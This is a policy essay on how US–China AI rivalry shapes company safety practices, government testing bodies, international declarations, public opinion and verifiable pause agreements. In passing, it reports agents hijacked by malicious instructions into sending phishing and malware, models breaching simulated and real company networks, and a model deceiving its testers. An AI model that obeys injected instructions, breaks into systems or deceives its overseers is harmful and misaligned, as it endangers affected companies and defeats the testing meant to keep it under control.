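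A company that mainly feared China would much rather lose to an American rival than to a Chinese one. It would share safety methods with American competitors, protect its models from theft even at great expense, and perhaps offer to merge its project with theirs, as OpenAI once envisioned in its Charter. Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing Chinese customers, which is consistent with fearing China, but the policy also makes its models harder to distill. Its redactions from METR's report don't show which rivals it fears more, because Chinese developers could also read anything METR published. It would be more revealing to know whether Anthropic would show OpenAI the redacted evidence in confidence.

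Timing would also help identify the cause. If companies shortened their safety tests mainly after strong releases by DeepSeek or Moonshot, competition from China would be the more likely explanation. If they did so mainly when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was about to release a model, domestic competition would be more likely. Checking this would require internal records of how companies chose release dates, which they don't normally publish.

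The public evidence so far points more to domestic competition than to competition with China. The clauses in the safety frameworks apply to any rival, and Amodei himself blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. OpenAI's pauses also suggest that it doesn't believe a few weeks' delay would hand China the lead. If American developers agreed to slow down, kept the agreement while competing with one another, and then abandoned it after a Chinese company released a better model, that would be strong evidence for the influence of Chinese competition.

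## What competition does to government safety policy and public opinion

Officials who think their country is in an AI race have a reason to ask whether each safety measure helps the other side. The small offices that Britain and the United States set up in 2023 to test advanced AI show some of the effects of this competition.

### Two institutes that dropped the word "safety"

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The same week, the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. A year later the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results.

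In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He justified the change as a way to protect people from hostile uses of AI, not as a response to competition with China. Most of the institute's work on catastrophic risk continued.

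The American change that June went further. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security", and turned the institute into CAISI. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and still tested whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It also had to compare American AI with "adversary" AI, track how widely people use foreign systems, and look for backdoors in them. It had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology by foreign governments too, which could include rules about the same dangers it tests for.

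The old institute had started a taskforce, TRAINS, that brings together experts from the defence, energy, health and intelligence agencies to test AI for national security risks. CAISI, as the institute is now called, was still expanding the taskforce in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

### What the American centre tests and publishes

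Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Lutnick called the first, released in September 2025, an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

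That safety finding is useful to any business choosing a model. But the centre also compared the models' running costs, counted their downloads and measured how often they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. Costs and downloads are more relevant to competition than to safety.

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two assessments still appeared in July, both of Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In the second, UK AISI and CAISI warned that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks, and that it had broken all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. Officials may have been more willing to publish bad news about a rival than about American companies, although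 Britain's part in the K3 test may also explain why that report came out.

Competition with China can also be an argument for openness. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish again, partly because its reports compare Chinese and American models and help businesses avoid unsafe ones. He added that public findings strengthen the American researchers and testing companies that build on them.

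The centre has also lost influence and leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor resigned within months. When the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, CAISI had apparently tested the model only days earlier, but its results seem to have affected the decision less than a struggle among the president's advisers did.

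By the autumn the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. Former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

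The American institute has little money. ABC News puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer adds half of a two-year loan to reach $15 million, and puts British funding at almost six times that. These comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, though Britain builds far fewer frontier models than the United States. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published on their new models in 2026 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one.

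Competition with China explains the centre's new duties much better than its weakness. Even an administration that cared only about beating China would want to know whether American models could leak secrets or help an attacker. The centre's troubles stem at least as much from the feud with Anthropic and from AI companies persuading Washington to let them regulate themselves.

### The order that Trump first refused to sign

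On 21 May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on frontier AI hours before it was due to take place. He said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, the former AI czar, had raised concerns. Trump privately signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

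This is unusually direct evidence that worry about the lead can weaken a safety policy, because the president gave it as his reason and the text became weaker within two weeks. But the worry may not have been the only cause. Companies that disliked the first draft had commercial reasons to oppose it, and Sacks could have objected on their behalf even without competition from China.

Even the weaker order gave the government a larger role in testing frontier models than it had had since Trump revoked Biden's order. The legal publisher Mondaq (2026) attributes the shift to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The administration had resisted rules made in the name of safety, but it was willing to act on hacking. It also tied the subject to competition. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial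 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American technology from foreign adversaries among the order's aims.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. Security agencies build classified tests of hacking ability and set a secret threshold. If a model reaches that threshold, the National Security Agency (NSA) can designate it a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer, which can refuse, for up to 30 days of access before trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive the model. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any power to require a licence for a model.

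The federation objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners. The federation wants government-funded research centres to check the tests, because they already have secure buildings and don't depend on developers for money. Treating AI as a security issue therefore brought testing back, but the tests cover mainly hacking and outsiders can't examine them.

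The Trump administration finished designing its voluntary hacking tests on 3 August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Trump had ordered the work in June, so the incidents may have sped up the tests but didn't inspire them. The White House still hadn't released the testing framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

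At the end of September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and he later commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. ABC News found that the administration hadn't said how it would check compliance. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports the president's support for self-regulation alongside a promise to preserve the lead over China. Dangerous incidents can make this administration act, then, but so far it has mostly asked companies to take voluntary measures.

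### International declarations, from Bletchley to the Paris Call

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States had imposed its chip controls on China a year earlier, so rivalry alone didn't prevent a common statement. Since then, governments have agreed more easily on broad aims than on who should check what developers do.

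| Meeting | Main promise | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Identify shared risks and develop policies for them | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Work out thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Cooperate voluntarily on trustworthy AI and wider access | Signed | Signed |
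| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The Seoul statement was the most specific of the early texts. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to work with companies to define when a model's risks become severe, such as when it helps people make chemical weapons or evades human oversight. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the statement, although the Chinese company Z.ai signed the separate company commitments.

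About 60 countries signed the Paris summit's declaration, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But the declaration barely mentioned catastrophic risk, and the French hosts had devoted much of the meeting to attracting investment. American rhetoric about a race was therefore only part of the reason these summits paid less attention to safety. European governments that wanted their own data centres and start-ups had also lost interest in it.

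The United States joined nearly 90 countries and organizations in endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary measures. But Michael Kratsios told delegates there that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The two texts that both the United States and China signed, at Bletchley and in New Delhi, let each government decide what to do.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is slightly more demanding, and only six countries signed it, along with ten companies, according to The Next Web. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. That would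 go far beyond what Washington or Beijing has accepted at any of these meetings.

At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and wouldn't allow anything that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). His stated objection was that rules would hold back innovation, and he didn't announce any new policy.

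At the same meeting, Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account also has Trump calling for cooperation, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism. Xi gives up little by taking this position while Washington refuses to negotiate global rules, and it helps China present itself as the responsible power. China did not join the Seoul statement or the Paris Call, which gives some reason to doubt how much outside checking it would accept.

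American officials have a serious argument for refusing global AI rules. Democratic governments would probably obey them because their courts and newspapers would expose violations, while a closed state could break them in secret. An international body could also give Beijing a say over what American companies may build. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a post that Transformer quotes, saying the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". On that view, safety depends on who writes the rules, and an agreement with China could be dangerous even if its contents were sensible. But the risk of secret cheating is a reason to demand inspections, which would make cheating harder, rather than to reject every global rule before anyone has drafted it.

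### What the race frame does to safety advocates in China

In Shanghai around the time of the 2025 World AI Conference, just after Trump had published the Action Plan, a Chinese participant complained to Samm Sacks that the plan's talk of a race hurt advocates of safety guardrails. A Chinese official who proposes a three-month test before a model's release has to answer colleagues who ask what the Americans will do in those three months, and Washington had just said it was racing. Xiao says more generally that when people see AI as a race, sharing information becomes politically sensitive, and anyone who proposes working with the other side seems to be conceding an advantage.

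Americans who talk to Chinese experts face this suspicion too. When Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international cooperation on AI with two Chinese scientists at the Capitol in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports. The head of a lobbying group funded by Meta said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

The Shanghai remark is weak evidence, since it comes second-hand from one unnamed person, who may also have had reasons to blame the Americans for a domestic defeat. The Chinese government's later actions don't look like a retreat from safety. At the same conference, it published its own plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organization. Two months later, a government-backed committee issued the revised safety framework, which discusses loss of human control. In February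 2025, China had also set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and laboratories, as a counterpart to the Western institutes.

However, none of these steps forces a Chinese developer to delay a model, and advocates would most need to win an argument about speed to get a rule that did. American rhetoric may have made binding rules harder for them to obtain while leaving them free to talk about safety. Successive drafts of Chinese regulations could show this. The participant's complaint would have much better support if officials removed testing requirements soon after an American announcement and cited competition as the reason.

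### Experiments and polls on the race frame

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested whether the way people describe the rivalry changes what Americans want. Their survey covered about 2,000 adults in June 2018. They first told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Then they randomly assigned people to read no article or one of three short news articles:

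- A nationalist article quoted a senior security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- A second article quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- A third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

All respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

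Most of the articles had little effect, but the one quoting Musk reduced the average strength of agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. This is not the share of people who changed their minds. The nationalist article had no clear effect on either statement.

The experiment can't show whether the race frame itself does harm, because even the people who read no article had just heard that an arms race was beginning. It only compares messages within that frame. Many respondents may also have already thought that China was strong. Each respondent rated one country. Of those asked about China, 52 per cent rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46 per cent of those asked about America said the same of its research. An article about the need to stay ahead would have told people who already saw China as strong little that was new.

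The finding about Musk's article needs some caution as well. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

The Hawking article also warned of a catastrophic war but had no comparable effect, so the result may depend on the speaker or the wording.

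The most useful finding for policy may be that people didn't see cooperation and more military AI as opposites. The correlation between their answers on the two was only −0.05, and 29 per cent of those who supported cooperation also wanted more military AI. The Musk article made people more likely to treat the two as alternatives. Politicians who tell voters to choose between safety and strength are therefore presenting a trade-off that many hadn't noticed.

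Polls generally find strong support for caution, though the results depend heavily on the wording. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about 1,000 Americans to choose between a careful approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people could have chosen it because they feared China.

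Gallup avoided this problem in a survey of more than 3,000 adults in spring 2025. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed with fewer rules. But the question didn't mention China, so we can't tell from it how many of the 80 per cent would change their minds if told that China would catch up. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask two random groups the same question and mention China to only one. The difference in support for rules between the groups would be the effect of mentioning China.

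### What surveys can't show about officials

Even a well-designed survey of the public is weak evidence of how officials think. Respondents read a short article once and bear no responsibility for their answers, whereas officials hear the same story for years from colleagues, intelligence briefings and companies, and may lose their jobs if a rival overtakes their country. Some probably chose to work on China because they already believed the United States was in a race with it.

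Researchers could run the same experiments on officials, but few officials would take part. With two groups of 500 people, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points, but with two groups of 100 the difference would have to be about 20 points. They could easily miss a smaller but still important effect. Officials might also give answers they are comfortable making public instead of their real views.

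Large majorities of Americans wanted safety rules in 2025, but a year later the federal government's main tests of frontier AI were still voluntary. If framing AI as a race with China has weakened safety policy, it has probably done so by persuading officials, or by giving companies a respectable argument to use with them, rather than by changing most voters' minds. The order that Trump refused to sign in May is better evidence of this than any poll. If the White House published that draft, readers could compare it with the version he signed in June and see which safeguards he had thought would endanger the American lead.

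## Slowing down only if China does: bargaining and agreements

Worry about the lead also limits what advocates of slower AI development can ask for. Most of them attach a condition, which is that China must slow down too. Step by step, they argue:

1. A slower pace would give researchers time to make AI safer.
2. If the United States slowed down alone, China would take the lead.
3. The United States should therefore slow down only if China does.

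Even campaigners for a complete stop mostly accept this condition. Pause AI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, primarily wants an international pause under a treaty that China signs. But the condition also suits people who don't want to slow down at all. If they think China would refuse, or would agree and then cheat, they can accept all three steps and still oppose every slowdown.

### How much time a lead can buy

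The second step is true of a long slowdown but not of a short one. If China's pace doesn't change, each month that American developers delay their models takes a month off their lead, however they spread the delay. Working at half speed for a year shortens the lead by six months, and so does stopping for six months. A lead of four to eight months therefore allows at most that much delay. If half of Chinese progress came from distillation, an eight-month lead could allow up to 16 months.

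If the United States alone took the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research, it would probably fall behind China. It does have time for several long rounds of testing, though, so people who refuse even those until China joins are asking for more than is needed to protect the US lead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on when a verified pause would hold, warns that domestic pacing rules can also raise the risk worldwide. For example, if the rules narrow the gap between the two countries, the one behind might gamble on catching up.

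*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that restraint can benefit the United States itself, because it gives rivals less reason to start a preventive war, and such a war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest a way to reassure China without giving up any of the US lead. The US government could pay to fix security flaws in widely used open-source software, which would protect Chinese users as well as American ones.

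### Whether China would follow

Chinese officials reacted badly when American developers called for a slowdown in September 2026. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, attributes the reaction partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. He doesn't expect the position to be permanent, because Chinese companies may start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

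The Qiushi article on an intelligence explosion, published two months later, is some evidence that he is right. But Chinese officials can take the danger seriously and still conclude that the United States should slow down first, or that China should slow down only if the United States does. In the second case, the two governments would be in an assurance game, and the solution is for both to commit at the same time.

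Brundage and Werner think China's choice depends partly on what Americans appear to want. If Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or put the country's resources behind a single company. China could also build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. Brundage and Werner therefore want Washington to make clear that it doesn't intend to use AI to destabilize the Chinese government.

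*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, notes that Amodei calls the higher forms of global agreement unlikely. He may be right about a treaty, but the US and Chinese governments have already agreed on a few smaller things.

### What the two governments have agreed

| Meeting | What came of it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI risks | Separate statements, no joint text |
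| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts by both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks about AI guardrails | Nothing signed |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military decisions | A US official's account on television |

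In Geneva, American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. Official safety talks then stopped for two years, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026).

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human must decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* treats this modest agreement as a starting point for further cooperation. The promise was easy to make because neither country had any known plan to let AI launch its missiles, but neither government can check whether the other is keeping it.

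Before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the risks of weaponization and runaway AI needed the leaders' attention, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two leaders discussed guardrails but signed nothing.

The September agreement is the best documented, because both governments published nearly the same text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". Both governments promised a channel for incidents.

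Neither "AI" nor "incident" has an agreed definition, and Stan noted that the White House didn't say what would count as an incident. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's, officials would presumably use the channel. It is much less clear whether they would report a model that had deceived its testers but stayed inside its developer's systems, although that might be the more useful warning. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, which suggests a fairly narrow purpose. Michael Kratsios said after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

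The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter if a malfunctioning AI system looked like an attack, but they had not yet signed it.

What happened in Shenzhen on 19 November is harder to establish. Press reports mentioned "minimum guardrails", which the Chinese account doesn't describe. The most definite claim comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day, which Reuters covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first described the commitment as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as saying that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions".

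The first promise would cover a drone choosing its own target, while the second might cover only the order to start an operation. "Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" of the Lima statement, because someone who approves a list of targets in two seconds is involved but hardly in control. Without a written text, nobody can tell which promise Xi made.

In the Reuters report, Bessent didn't mention the incident channel or the November dialogue. The best test of the September agreement is whether officials held that dialogue and can now reach each other quickly. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

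### Amodei's plan and Beijing's reply

In his September essay, Amodei called for coordination with China and asked Washington not to sell it powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling and remote access. In November he again wanted coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also welcomed the incident channel.

China's commerce ministry called the first essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post like White House policy. The Global Times quoted three researchers who made similar criticisms. Xiang Ligang said Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly wants to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian noted that Anthropic competes with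 Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a director of robotics and AI research in Shenzhen, said a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will settle national security questions.

Amodei's two requests are less contradictory than his Chinese critics suggest. A longer lead would let American developers spend more time on safety while no agreement exists, and it might also help them get one. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that Washington extend the lead partly to gain leverage in negotiations. But leverage only works if Washington is willing to give something up in return, and Amodei doesn't offer to relax the controls.

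Without such an offer, Chinese officials have good reason to see a mutual slowdown as a bad deal. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries halve their pace. The gap in capability stays the same, but Chinese developers now need 16 months to reach the level of today's best American model. If chip controls slow them further, they may never catch up. Even a Chinese official who sincerely fears losing control of AI could refuse those terms.

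### Trading restrictions for a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to hold back Chinese AI development from outside, and to use that threat to get a deal that binds both countries. The obvious tools are tighter limits on chips, rented compute and distillation.

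An example with invented numbers shows what the threat could achieve. Suppose China values drawing level with the United States at 10, staying second at 2 and a disaster at 0. Without a deal, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If there is no disaster, China has a 50 per cent chance of drawing level. Having no deal is then worth

0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 4.8

A deal that removed all risk of disaster but kept China second would be worth only 2 to China, so China would refuse it. It would accept a safe deal that gave it at least a 35 per cent chance of drawing level. If throttling would cut China's chance of drawing level without a deal to 20 per cent, having no deal would be worth only 2.88, and China would settle for a safe deal with an 11 per cent chance of drawing level. The threat of throttling reduces what the United States must concede, but in this example it doesn't make permanent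 second place acceptable to China.

Better evidence of danger could also make China willing to accept less in a deal. If Chinese leaders put the chance of disaster without a deal at 60 per cent, no deal would be worth 2.4 to them even without throttling, and they would settle for a 5 per cent chance of drawing level. Showing Chinese scientists how American models have misbehaved might therefore be as useful as a new export rule, and it would give China less reason to retaliate.

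Goldstein and Salib's proposal has several weak points, but they are probably right that China won't agree to stay second in AI. In 2020 China refused to join US-Russian talks on nuclear weapons, saying its own arsenal was much smaller.

One obstacle to an agreement is that the concession China needs would remove the lead that makes a deal feel safe to Americans. The simplest fair deal would cap AI capabilities at roughly the level of today's best American models. Chinese developers could reach that level in four to eight months at their present pace, and both countries would then stay there. If a Chinese project secretly broke the rules, it would start from the same level as American developers, and Americans would have no lead to protect them. Many of the officials who would have to approve such a deal care most about keeping that lead.

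Washington would also find it hard to convince China that either its threat or any relief would last, because it has tightened and loosened its chip rules many times since 2022. After Washington lifted a restriction, a president could restore it by having an agency rewrite a rule. If the United States offered chips, it would face the opposite problem, because it couldn't take them back after China cheated. Letting Chinese companies rent compute would be a better offer, since American providers could cut off their access.

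The threat may weaken every year. Brundage and Werner think the controls have slowed China but won't stop it from eventually getting very powerful AI. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own technology stack, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". If they are that far behind, Washington still has time to bargain, but carrying out the threat would give China another reason to end its reliance on American chips. China can make threats too, as it showed in 2025 by restricting rare earths.

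Thorbecke objects to trading safety for economic concessions and wants to keep the safety talks separate from the economic contest. Each side would need to learn what the other fears about AI and how it is addressing those fears, so that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for speeding up recklessly. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. An explicit threat to throttle Chinese AI would seem to confirm that warning.

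Her approach suits measures that require little sacrifice, such as the incident channel. A real slowdown would require both countries to sacrifice a great deal, and it is hard to see how they could negotiate one without discussing chips, which largely determine how fast each can go. Negotiators can use the two approaches in sequence, starting with easy safety measures and seeking a larger bargain later, but only if Washington doesn't open the talks with a threat.

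### What inspectors could check

Even a government that wanted a deal would need to know whether the other side was keeping it. Most proposals for checking this start with advanced chips, because frontier training needs large numbers of them and they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes one such proposal in detail, Plan A, which Larsen and colleagues wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Researchers also have to work more openly.

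The amount of compute a cheat would need gives a sense of how hard the inspectors' job would be. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An H200 running at 40 per cent of its top speed would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run of that size would need

6.6 × 10²⁵ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 21,000 chips

The chips would use about 30 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. Satellites and electricity records would easily reveal a data centre of several gigawatts, but a 30-megawatt site would be harder to spot because a large factory can use that much. DeepSeek's V3.1 took about an eighteenth as much compute as GPT-5. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek would have needed about 1,200 chips, which could fit in an ordinary office building and would use less than 2 megawatts.

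Counting chips would help more than measuring electricity, but only if the count was very accurate. If China had a million advanced chips and inspectors found 99 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in a little over six months. China would also have to declare smuggled chips, and Beijing might not have a full list of them. SemiAnalysis estimates that China has 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips, which would be enough for about 50 such runs at once. An agreement would probably need an amnesty so that owners could declare illegal chips without losing them.

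Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing. A data center looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should regularly record snapshots of their work, so that inspectors could rerun part of a declared training job and check whether the results match. Such inspections could expose trade secrets or the models themselves. Anthropic has redacted evidence from a study by evaluators it chose itself, so it would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors, and DeepSeek would be just as unlikely to welcome American ones. Sealed equipment or inspectors from a third country might help.

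Inspectors could not count algorithmic improvements, which can fit on a page and let a small cluster do the work of a large one. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, after three years a training run matching GPT-5's would need only about 800 chips and just over 1 megawatt. A fixed limit on compute would therefore allow increasingly capable models, so negotiators would have to lower it regularly or restrict some kinds of research. Enforcing research limits would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, and a closed state could probably hide a small team for years.

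*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a pause can survive some cheating, but only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance. Suppose a secret project would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead, inspectors would discover it after four months, and the other country would need five more to catch up. The other country would then catch up with three months to spare. But if both countries doubled their stock of chips every year during the pause, after two years the same project might take only three months and succeed before inspectors found it. A pause on training that allows unlimited chip production could therefore become less stable the longer it lasts.

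This creates a verification problem for Goldstein and Salib. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated and building monitoring into chips. Inspectors can trace chips more easily when TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones than when China makes millions in its own factories. If throttling speeds up China's chip industry, it could bring Beijing into negotiations while making a deal harder to verify.

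Verifying large training runs seems feasible within a few years if both governments want it, but verifying small runs or algorithms does not. The tools barely exist yet, and Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as nascent. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

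Hostile states have inspected each other before. *Who Can Say No?* points to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range land-based missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk, checking what left it. The treaty worked for a long time even though the governments did not trust each other. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

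The comparison is weakest on cheating. A few hidden missiles would have mattered little in 1990, because each side had thousands of other nuclear weapons and could still destroy the other. A hidden AI project might matter far more if recursive self-improvement turned a short lead into a decisive one. But if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, a country would gain much less by cheating, and the US and China could accept less perfect inspections.

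Missiles have no peaceful use, whereas the chips that train a dangerous model can also be used by a hospital. The Soviet Union and the United States had roughly equal nuclear forces, so neither had to accept a permanently inferior position. Governments owned the missiles, but private companies own most of the chips and models, and those companies would lose money during a pause.

Ending an AI agreement could be more dangerous than ending a missile treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which imagines a deal between China and the NATO countries, considers how it might end if it achieves its purpose or if a signatory wants to leave before then. The paper argues that negotiators should design the agreement so that it is more likely to last until it achieves its purpose. For example, they could agree in advance what evidence of safety would allow training to restart,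 and require long notice from any country that leaves. Otherwise, a country that had stockpiled chips for five years could leave and rush to develop AI before anyone else was ready.

Chinese officials may also draw a different lesson from the Cold War. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied, according to Townhall. Arms control didn't cause the Soviet collapse, but Americans who present it as a model are still comparing China to the side that lost.

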